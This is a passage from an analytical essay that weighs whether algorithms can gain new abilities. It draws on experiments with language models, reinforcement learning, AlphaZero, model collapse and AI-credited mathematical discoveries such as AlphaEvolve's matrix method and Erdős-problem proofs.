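People chose to compare distance and period, and they needed a good deal of astronomy to work out the distances from angles in the sky. The programmer supplied the assumption that y is proportional to some power of x, which plays the same role as the parity assumption and would fail on data that don't fit it. These choices are not the law itself, though a defender can fairly say they were the hard part. Kepler too started from measurements that others had made and a conviction that the planets followed simple mathematical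 rules.

Mappouras allows a system in the generating state to use data from its surroundings, so his account seems to cover the program. If it does, a four-step algorithm can do what Mappouras and Rossides say no algorithm can. If the fitting routine disqualifies the program, Kepler's way of looking for patterns also disqualifies him. The same reasoning applies to Turing and the cribs.

The defender could also say that the program learned from nature, so the functional information was already in the solar system and the program only received it. But by that reasoning, Kepler only received it too. If learning from nature counts as training, then all empirical science is training, and the growth of human knowledge is no longer evidence that anyone has ever been in the generating state.

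The same problem affects the "generational test", which Mappouras regards as probably the ultimate test. The output of one AI model is the only training data for the next, and the models pass if a later generation can do something that the original couldn't. He compares this to the way humans add to their knowledge from one generation to the next, but each human generation also makes new observations.

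## Controlled experiments on whether models gain new abilities

An experiment can test whether a model has gained a capability by comparing the model at two different times. The experimenter has to know that the model lacked the capability at the start and what it received in the meantime. Both are difficult with a large language model because outsiders rarely know what is in the training data. Researchers therefore either ask for something the data probably lacked or control the data themselves.

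### The clock and the stop sign

Mappouras tested whether four chat systems could draw unusual pictures. The systems were ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta AI (running Llama 4). Every time he asked, all four correctly explained how an analogue clock shows the time and where the hands are at half past six. He counted this as non-functional information. He then asked each system to draw a clock showing half past six. Most clock pictures online show 10:10 or 2:50, because people like how those positions look, so he assumed that the systems had not already learned to draw 6:30.

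Grok, Gemini and Meta AI never got it right, even after he explained what was wrong with their pictures. ChatGPT also failed in a new chat. After some preparatory questions and feedback, it sometimes drew a clock with a single hand pointing at the six, which Mappouras calls somewhat correct. (That is generous, since the hour hand should be halfway to seven.)

The results were similar for the hexagonal stop sign. All four systems could describe a hexagon, but three kept drawing octagons, some with a few sides shorter than the rest. ChatGPT sometimes drew a hexagon after hints, then failed again in the next chat. Mappouras concluded that none of the systems had reached his threshold.

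The clock-drawing failures are weaker evidence than they look, even though doctors use a similar task to look for signs of dementia. Mappouras mentions "multiple attempts" without giving a number, so ChatGPT may have succeeded one time in three or one time in fifty. He also had to guess what was in the training data, and a picture that is rare online can still turn up many times in a collection of billions.

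A bigger problem is that chat products of that period often passed picture requests to a separate image generator. If that happened here, one model described the clock and another drew it, with only a short written prompt connecting them. The failure would then show that the image generator had a strong tendency to draw 10:10, and would be weak evidence of whether the language model could use what it knew. Mappouras noticed that ChatGPT's two clocks looked so different that separate processes might have produced them. He could have tested the language models more directly by asking each one to write a short program that draws the clock.

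The systems also had no way to keep what they learned, because a chat doesn't change a model's parameters. ChatGPT was bound to lose the hexagon when the conversation ended. A model with fixed parameters can draw the sign consistently only if it could do so from the start, in which case it hasn't gained a new ability.

Finally, under Mappouras's rules, a single pass is enough and a failure proves nothing. In January 2021 OpenAI introduced its image generator DALL·E with pictures of armchairs shaped like avocados, which were presumably even rarer online than pictures of clocks showing 6:30. By the reasoning he applies to clocks, DALL·E had already crossed the threshold. He would probably call the armchair a combination of familiar things, but a hexagonal stop sign is also a combination of familiar things.

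Trying the same requests on newer image generators wouldn't settle much either. Mappouras told Mind Matters that developers can fix such failures with a better set of training pictures, and he writes in his paper that a model improved this way would still not have shown general intelligence.

### Training only on the past

Mappouras's single-discipline test limits a model's training to what one field knew by some past date, to avoid guesses about training data. The idea came from an interview in which someone asked Sam Altman whether GPT-5, trained only on the physics of Newton's time, could arrive at Einstein's theory of gravity. Mappouras would accept a much smaller step, such as any minor advance made soon after Newton. He told Mind Matters that he hasn't run the test himself.

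The closest anyone has come to such an experiment so far is training a model on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter language model they trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English published before 1931. They want to find out whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as those in a 1935 helicopter patent, Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and a 1942 photocopying patent. They also quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Their April 2026 report doesn't describe any such rediscovery.

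To test programming ability, researchers showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few functions in Python, a language from 1991, and asked them to write others. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than counterparts trained on the modern web, but they slowly improved with more computing power for training. Every correct answer was either a one-line program or a small change to one of the examples.

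In the most interesting case, the model saw a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write one to decode it. It copied the line and changed one plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but the line has only 77 characters, so a program that tried every one-character change would find the answer among about 7,000 candidates. The model needed at most 100 attempts, which is much better than blind search. Letter-shifting ciphers are ancient, though, and pre-1931 books explain how to undo them. The model expressed a familiar idea in an unfamiliar notation, using examples that Mappouras's third rule would probably not allow.

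Keeping the future out of the training data also proved difficult. Old books can contain modern introductions and footnotes, and some modern documents carry the wrong date. Levine and colleagues filtered out text with anachronistic phrases, but an earlier, smaller version of the model could still name the president in 1936 and several of the laws he signed. The 13-billion-parameter model can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. It still describes a second world war as unlikely, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. A model can therefore contain a fact that doesn't show up when someone asks about it. If such a model did propose general relativity, the researchers would have to rule out that the theory had leaked into its training data, for example through a modern footnote.

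A failure would also be hard to interpret, because the old text came from scans. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on the output of conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. If such a model never produces the idea of the helicopter, errors in the scanned text may be the reason.

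### Counting attempts with pass@k

Reinforcement learning allows a more direct comparison because researchers can test the same model before and after training. In the version that caused the dispute, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a mathematics or programming problem. A program marks each answer right or wrong, usually by comparing it with a known answer or running tests. Training then makes the right answers more likely. Models trained this way score much higher, but the training might only make them more reliable at producing answers they could already produce occasionally.

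To find out, researchers use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A problem that it solves 1% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of counting as solved at *k* = 256. In practice, researchers collect *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of *k* would include at least one of them:

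pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 2 correct answers out of 10, for example, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

A model can get better at *k* = 1 and worse at large *k*. Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Training raises A to 90% but reduces B to zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A.

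Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that involve pictures. The trained models won when each model had one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at *k* = 128. The results for a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems that it had not trained on show the change during training:

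| Training steps | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On a 2024 competition with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' abilities come from the base model and are limited by it. Their programming results contain one exception, which could easily be chance. In a batch of about fifty problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model hadn't, while failing four that the starting model had solved.

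The researchers worried that the base models might be getting the right answers by luck, so they read the reasoning behind successes on the hardest problems. On one set of 25 such problems, the base model had at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24. This is reassuring, but chains of reasoning are hard to judge. The paper presents one base-model solution as correct although it contains two mistakes that cancel out. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. Its method of subtracting one total from the other is sound, but it got the right answer by luck, because both totals were 100 too low.

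### Does a rare success count as a capability?

Training could still have added a capability even if every result in that paper is right. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts can't solve it reliably. By Mappouras's standard, which excludes lucky guesses, the trained model has a capability that the base model lacks, and the table shows that the gain extends to problems not used in training.

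The training also fits his third rule surprisingly well, since the marks are the pass-or-fail feedback he allows. He could say that the base model's occasional successes show the functional information was already there. But if a rare success is enough for information to count as functional, a system that finds a solution by chance and learns to repeat it never gains anything, even though the threshold was meant to detect that kind of change.

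The meaning of "already in it" depends on *k*. At *k* = 1, pass@k measures something close to a capability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large *k*, even picking words at random would eventually produce a correct solution, so at that extreme pass@k shows only that the answer is reachable. They argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts are realistic. That is true if someone can check the answers, but a user who can't identify the correct answer among 1,024 gains little from having it there.

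Their finding reveals a weakness in this kind of training, because a model can learn only from answers it produces. For a problem that the model solves half the time, marking an answer right or wrong provides one bit of information. For one that it solves once in a thousand attempts, a mark provides about 0.01 bits on average, since nearly every attempt fails as expected. Yue and colleagues add that the number of possible answers in ordinary language is enormous, so the model has to rely on habits from its earlier training, and anything far from those habits is usually nonsense and earns no reward. They describe this as a limit of current methods, and suggest more training, better exploration and longer interaction with an environment. Distillation, in which a model trains on the worked solutions of a stronger one, did raise the whole pass@k curve in their tests. This corresponds to what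 Mappouras calls the training state, with the stronger model as the teacher.

### Results that point the other way

Longer training seems to help. In *ProRL* (2025), a group at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. They reported that on some tasks, including some that the base model never solved, the trained model stayed ahead however many attempts the base model had. The gains were small where the base model was already strong. This fits an objection that Yuan, Chen and colleagues raise in the blog post accompanying *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), that the pessimistic result holds only on tasks where the base model does well given many attempts. On one of Yue and colleagues' benchmarks, the base model already reached 96.2% at *k* = 256, which left little room for improvement.

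A falling total can also hide gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. A fair number became solvable during training, but the model stopped being able to solve others, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. Updating the model only on the problems with the lowest success rates raised pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above the base model's. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) focuses on the losses and proposes a way to protect against them on problems the base model can only just solve. It holds that going beyond the base model still requires something else, such as distillation, search or tools, although its evidence comes from one family of models and two mathematics benchmarks.

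The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on what the model has seen earlier. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning only sharpened models that had already studied worked solutions to the same questions. When it was applied directly to a partly trained model that had not seen the solutions, both pass@1 and pass@32 went up. The paper attributes this difference to the partly trained model having to find its own solutions, while the others mostly refined the ones they had been shown.

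*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how training can enable a model to solve longer problems without teaching it any new step. The chance of completing a long solution is roughly the product of the chances of getting each step right. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will complete a thirty-step solution about once in 44,000 attempts, so it will almost certainly fail even with 256 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will succeed about one time in five. The base model could already perform every step, but for practical purposes it lacked the ability to solve the whole problem.

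The changes inside the model look less impressive. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that this kind of training changes which answers a model finally gives but leaves its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely as they were. This is evidence about how the model improves, but it doesn't show whether the improved performance is a new capability, because capability here depends on which outputs a system reliably gives.

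### Choosing a strategy that nobody assigned

All these experiments start with models whose earlier training nobody can fully describe. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) avoids much of this problem by using an artificial arithmetic with only eleven numbers, in which counting past the last one returns to zero. Arbitrary labels replace the digits and change from problem to problem, so a model gets little help from sums it has seen before.

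Some problems give a starting number and a series of operations. In arithmetic modulo 11, for example, starting from 7, adding 3 gives 10, adding 10 gives 9, and multiplying by 4 gives 3. Other problems give the result and ask for the starting number. A solver can tackle either kind by working forwards through the operations or backwards from the end, but working forwards is much easier when the start is known, and working backwards is easier when the result is known.

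The researchers taught a small model only to work forwards, another only to work backwards, and a third to do both. The third model's examples used one strategy or the other at random, whichever kind of problem it was. All three models reached about 80% accuracy on problems of two to five steps. Reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps then separated them:

| Strategies in the examples | Accuracy on longer problems after training |
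|---|---|
| Forwards only | about 60% |
| Backwards only | about 50% |
| Both, chosen at random | at least 95% |

Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that the third model had learned to work forwards when it knew the start and backwards when it knew the result. They describe this as choosing among existing strategies and say they saw no new ones emerge.

The forwards-only model never learned to work backwards, even though doing so would have earned it many more rewards. This is probably the clearest sign of a limit in any of these experiments. But the model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained for at most 1,000 steps, so the result doesn't show what a larger model or a longer search would find.

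Calling the third model's success "selection" understates it. Its examples contained both strategies but no information about when to use each, because the researchers had chosen between them at random. The model learned when to use each from marks on its own answers, then applied what it had learned consistently, which raised its accuracy. This is a small discovery, but it seems to meet all of Mappouras's requirements.

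### Putting learned skills together

Yuan and colleagues studied whether a model can learn to combine skills. They taught it a set of functions that change strings of letters. Suppose f reverses a string and g repeats its last letter. Then f turns "cat" into "tac", and g turns that into "tacc". A model may be able to apply f and g separately but still fail to work out g(f(x)).

Yuan and colleagues explain in their blog post that reinforcement learning on single functions improved the model at those functions but didn't teach it to combine them. After reinforcement learning on simple combinations, the model could apply pairs of functions it had never seen together, and longer chains than any in its training. The skill also carried over to a different task, provided the model had already learned that task's basic operations. Ordinary training to predict the next word, using the same data, had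 none of these effects.

Later work supports the main result. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used 24 of the same string functions and added ten ways of routing outputs from one function to another. Reinforcement learning again substantially improved performance on combinations of different depths. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined actual problems so that a model needed the answer to one to solve the next. Models trained on two-part problems also did better on three-part ones. This may be partly because a model can rarely get the final answer right with the wrong intermediate answer, so grading the final answer indirectly checks the earlier step too.

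Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw similar improvement on longer chains in their own experiments, but they describe it as strengthening an existing strategy, while Yuan and colleagues call it a new skill. They disagree much more about the meaning of "new" than about what the models did. Mappouras and Rossides could accept all of these results and still call them mere combinations, but only under the strict definition of novelty that also excludes Euclid's method.

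### Learning from the rules of a game

Self-play shows how far a program can get with marks alone. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without any human games to study. Its programmers gave it the rules and a learning method, which works roughly like this:

1. Start with a neural network whose parameters are random. For any position, the network rates the possible moves and estimates who will win.
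2. Let the program play against itself. Before each move, it uses the network to guide a search through possible continuations, then plays a move that the search favours.
3. When the game ends, use the rules to determine the result.
4. Adjust the network so that its ratings come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the actual results. Then go back to step 2.

The search lets the network learn from itself. Moves chosen by looking ahead are usually better than those the network would choose without search, so training on them improves the network. The next search then starts from better initial choices and looks further ahead. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest.

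Mappouras told Mind Matters that an AI plays chess like an average person because it has average knowledge. This may be true of some language models that learned chess from text, but it is certainly wrong about AlphaZero, which did not learn from human knowledge.

AlphaZero also seems to pass Mappouras's generational test, in which each model trains only on the previous one's output. The early versions moved almost at random, the program generated its own training games, and later versions found winning moves that the early ones couldn't. The test requires only one such gain, and Mappouras writes that a model that passes has shown general intelligence beyond doubt. AlphaZero kept adjusting the same network instead of training a fresh one each time, but this difference is unimportant. A stronger objection is that the winning moves were derivable from the program from the start, though they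 were not explicit in it and the untrained program couldn't find them in the time it had for a move.

Some of what AlphaZero learned was new to people as well. Lisa Schut and colleagues later searched its network for concepts that were absent from human games but that another player could learn. They taught these concepts to four chess grandmasters by showing them positions along with AlphaZero's moves. All four then did better on new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Four players is a small sample, and practice could account for some of the improvement. Even so, this is a rare case of people among the world's best at a task learning something from a machine.

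According to Yue and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that played only Go, could start from nothing while language models can't, partly because it had far fewer options to search. A Go player has at most 361 places to put a stone. A language model writing a proof has tens of thousands of choices for every word, and random writing never earns a reward. The rules of chess also determine the result of every finished game, but no comparable rules determine whether an answer is right for most questions that people ask a language model.

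### Training on a model's own output

Mappouras thinks researchers have already run the generational test on modern AI, unintentionally, and that the models failed. He is referring to experiments on *model collapse*, a gradual loss of quality when each model trains on the previous one's output. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on the output of the one before it. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church architecture had turned into a list of differently coloured jackrabbits.

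A bag of words illustrates why this happens. Suppose you start with 1,000 different words and fill a new bag by drawing a word 1,000 times, copying it and putting it back each time. Some words will be drawn repeatedly and others not at all, so only about 632 of the original words reach the new bag. After ten rounds, each drawing from the newest bag, about 158 are left. A word that disappears can't return, and rare words tend to disappear first. Language models also make mistakes, so their output can drift into nonsense as well as lose rare material.

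The same thing would happen to people. If scribes copy a manuscript only from the most recent copy, errors accumulate, and nobody takes this as evidence that scribes lack intelligence. Neither process favours good copies over bad ones.

Keeping the original data largely prevents the collapse. Shumailov and colleagues found that the damage was much smaller if each generation also trained on a tenth of the original text. In another 2024 paper, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues added each generation's output to the existing data. They proved for a simple statistical model that the error stays below a fixed limit however many generations follow, but keeps growing if each generation's output replaces the earlier data. In the bag example, keeping the first bag means that no word is ever lost.

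Mappouras accepts that real data helps, but he told Mind Matters that adding it breaks his third rule, which is a reasonable reading of the rule. Retaining old data also only prevents loss. It doesn't explain how a later generation could do more than the first, so these replies don't show that a model can pass his test.

Checking the output can do that, and his third rule permits it. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem one time in ten. If the next model trains on everything the first one wrote, nine-tenths of its examples are wrong. If a checker first removes the wrong answers, all its examples are right, and the next model may solve such problems most of the time. The checker needn't know how to solve them. For a game it needs only the rules, for a program some tests, and for a mathematics problem perhaps the answer, which somebody has usually worked out already. In that last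 case, a defender of Mappouras can fairly say that a teacher was involved, though the teacher passed on only whether each answer was right, not how to solve the problem.

A model can also produce training data that is better than its usual answers by breaking a task into parts. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how to do this with string functions like those Yuan and colleagues used. The initial model has practised single functions and pairs, and the new tasks are chains of four or five. To label a chain, the model applies one function at a time, using each answer as the next input, and the combined steps become a training example for the whole chain. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, about 96% of its four-step examples will be correct, even if it usually fails when it tries the whole chain at once. Without a checker, the other 4% also go into the next model's training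 data.

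## Discoveries credited to AI systems as evidence

A program that checks answers can also confirm a previously unknown result, and several discoveries that companies now credit to AI were made this way. These discoveries were new to a whole field, so they are closer to what Mappouras and Rossides mean by innovation than success on string puzzles is. But the conditions were usually less controlled, so for each discovery we need to ask what the system received and what people contributed.

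### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

A matrix is a grid of numbers. The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, at the price of extra additions. We can treat a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 matrix whose entries are themselves 2×2 matrices, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), 49 remained the record for general number systems until AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, found a method with 48 for matrices of complex numbers in 2025. (Methods with 46 already existed, but they rely on *ab* being equal to *ba*. This fails when the entries are themselves matrices, so those methods don't extend to larger grids.)

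The small saving compounds with each level of application. At five levels, the method multiplies two 1,024×1,024 matrices using about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method.

*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve's procedure, which is roughly this:

1. Keep a collection of candidate programs, each with a score.
2. Show some of the better ones to a language model and ask it for a changed version.
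3. Run the changed program and calculate its score with a fixed formula.
4. Add it to the collection if it did well, then go back to step 2.

The candidates for this problem were programs that *search* for ways to multiply matrices. Google DeepMind's researchers supplied the problem, the scoring formula and a standard numerical search program, which the language model then modified. Checking the answer took no judgement, because anyone can expand the 48 products with ordinary algebra and see whether they add up to the sixteen entries of the correct result. Within weeks, other researchers presented a version that needs no complex numbers, in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025).

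The method is a capability in this report's sense because a computer can apply it to any two 4×4 matrices. It was not explicit in AlphaEvolve at the start. As far as anyone knows, no such method existed for the language model to copy, and the starting program contained only a way of searching. The method was derivable if we count the model's parameters, the scoring formula and the random numbers as part of the specification, because together they determined everything that happened. It was also reachable, but it was reachable in the four-line interpreter of a universal machine too.

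The search for an adding table had the same structure but involved only 5,832 tables. A method with 48 products has 2,304 coefficients. Even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁰⁹⁹ candidates, too many to try in order. The language model's proposals helped make the search feasible, and the model had learned to write programs largely from code that people wrote. A defender of the 2025 theorem can fairly say that people taught AlphaEvolve how to change programs sensibly. Those people didn't know the 48-product method, so they didn't teach it to AlphaEvolve.

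AlphaEvolve can also find a working solution without identifying why it works. In an experiment from *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), researchers asked it for a construction that worked for every whole number *n*, but scored it only when *n* was a perfect square. It found the best solution for all the perfect squares. Some of its programs produced that solution directly, while others happened to reach it without using the mathematical principle behind it. Mappouras might call this a lack of understanding, but his threshold doesn't require understanding.

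People can also do more of the work. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a case in which researchers already had an optimisation program for bounding how fast the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply very large matrices must grow with their size. AlphaEvolve improved that program, and the researchers then recomputed the resulting bound in exact fractions to rule out rounding errors.

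### A test that counts the failures

AlphaEvolve's successes don't show how often such systems fail, and some claimed successes turn out not to be discoveries. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). GPT-5 had instead found solutions that people had already published. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, had listed the problems as open because he didn't know of those solutions.

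Bloom later helped to design a better test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 conjectures that Bloom chose from 652 open problems on his site because he considered them the most interesting and difficult. The model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Each attempt is limited to $300 of computing and 72 hours. The model can use mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022, but has no internet access or human guidance.

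A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. (Astra's prices weren't public yet, so its attempts accidentally ran to about $550. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore didn't count a third solution, which had cost $405.) They also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five:

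| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each problem solved. The 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures produced nothing.

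This is much better evidence than a company's announcement. Nobody knew a solution to any of the 68 in August 2026, so Astra can't have memorised one. People chose the problems, checked the formal statements and built the tools, but they didn't steer the proofs. The test may understate what the models can do, because a model can have a correct argument but run out of money before it finishes translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example, an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean.

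By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 initially open problems as solved, with or without AI. Many of those solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and it grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking on average.

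Most results came from one fixed procedure, which thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) describes as mostly a single prompt telling the model to solve the problem even if it was open. The exceptions include the best-known result, which concerns the Riemann zeta function, a function closely tied to the prime numbers. People also edited the paper on that result to make it more readable.

If each family answers one problem, the model succeeded about 9% of the time. This is only a rough guide because, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports, OpenAI chose the problems and published the results it judged significant enough. Some of the results may also be wrong. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a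 day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* estimates that about a third of the results came with formal proofs. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) put the figure at about 42% of the main results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the papers to be correct or fixable but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about those without a Lean check. They are slow to read because some are so badly written that experts can't follow them.

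Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to check that this statement matches the original problem. The argument in a paper can also differ from the proof in the code. A month earlier, OpenAI had published a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

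It is also unclear how independent that solution was. OpenAI says it began the project after hearing a rumour, which it later connected to two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that the two had been working on the problem and alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. A Lean file can't settle the matter because it contains the proof but doesn't record where the ideas came from.

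### An enzyme system and the Riemann Hypothesis

The same problem is harder to resolve when people and a model work together. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. But a group in Copenhagen told the New York Times that it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

If the group's account is right, Claude got much of the relevant information from the people whose work it supposedly went beyond. Its output could still have included something they had missed. To check, an outsider would need to compare the full conversations with the group's notes from before it used Claude. Until someone does, the claim is weak evidence of new functionality, and "helped to discover" is vague enough to apply whether or not Claude added anything new.

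The division of labour is somewhat clearer in the most famous case. On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits he doesn't yet fully understand them.

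The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. The organisation that develops Lean endorsed it the next day, as did the Mathlib Initiative, another group that works on formal proofs, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

Mind Matters had suggested this problem as a test of Mappouras's threshold, but the proof doesn't satisfy his rules because Alpöge told Claude far more than whether each attempt had passed or failed. Still, it would be odd to give Claude no credit for steps that its collaborator can't yet explain.

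### Does recombining known methods count as discovery?

A sceptic can accept that these results are correct but argue that the systems only recombined what people already knew. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, called the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it relies on structures people created, according to *FT* (2026), 72news.ru's Russian summary of a Financial Times article.

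The proof of problem 548 is a good test of this reply because it is short. A graph is a set of points, some joined by edges, and a tree is a connected graph with no loops. In 1962 Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a graph with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges must contain every tree with *k* points. For *k* = 4 the limit is *n* edges. A graph made of separate triangles has exactly *n* edges and contains no tree with four points, so the limit can't be lower.

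As Adamczewski and Bloom summarise it, Astra's proof goes like this:

1. List every possible ordering of the *n* points. In each ordering, count the points joined to the first one, and add up these counts.
2. If the graph has *m* edges, the total is 2*m*(*n* − 1)!, because each edge has two ends and each end comes first in (*n* − 1)! orderings.
3. Suppose the graph doesn't contain a particular tree with *k* points. An argument by induction then shows that the total is at most (*k* − 2)*n*!.
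4. So 2*m*(*n* − 1)! ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*!, which simplifies to *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2. A graph with more edges than that must contain the tree.

The sceptic is right that the proof combines two standard methods, induction and counting the same thing in two ways. But mathematicians knew both methods throughout the 64 years the conjecture was open, and they proved many special cases without settling it, because the hard part was working out what to count.

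Human discoveries also fail the sceptic's standard. Strassen's method consists of additions, subtractions and multiplications, so it would not be new either, and neither would Euclid's. Stepanov relied on structures that earlier mathematicians had built, as Alpöge later relied on Stepanov. Caraiani objects for a different reason. She thinks mathematics is about building and understanding structures, and was never only about proving results.

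A more useful standard would be how far a result is from earlier work. Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems AI systems had solved before the test were obscure, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. He makes exceptions for a few, including the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, a famous problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He also warns that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one, and that even famous problems are sometimes solved by a small change that everyone had missed. He expects it to take time to work out how Astra's proof of problem 571 relates to existing research.

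By this standard, Strassen's method is new, and the proof of problem 548 probably is too. But experts have to apply the standard case by case, so it can't be the basis for a theorem about all algorithms.

The sceptic's better reply is that people asked the questions. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that finding the right question is often harder. We don't know who posed the questions in OpenAI's October release. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed them itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's question about this.

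### From a new result to a lasting ability

Companies usually announce only their successes. When OpenAI presented ten mathematical results in August 2026, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also failed to solve other major problems, but it didn't disclose how many, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. Without that number, we can't estimate how capable the system is. Unreported failures matter less for the claim that *no* algorithm can create new functionality, since a single counterexample would refute it.

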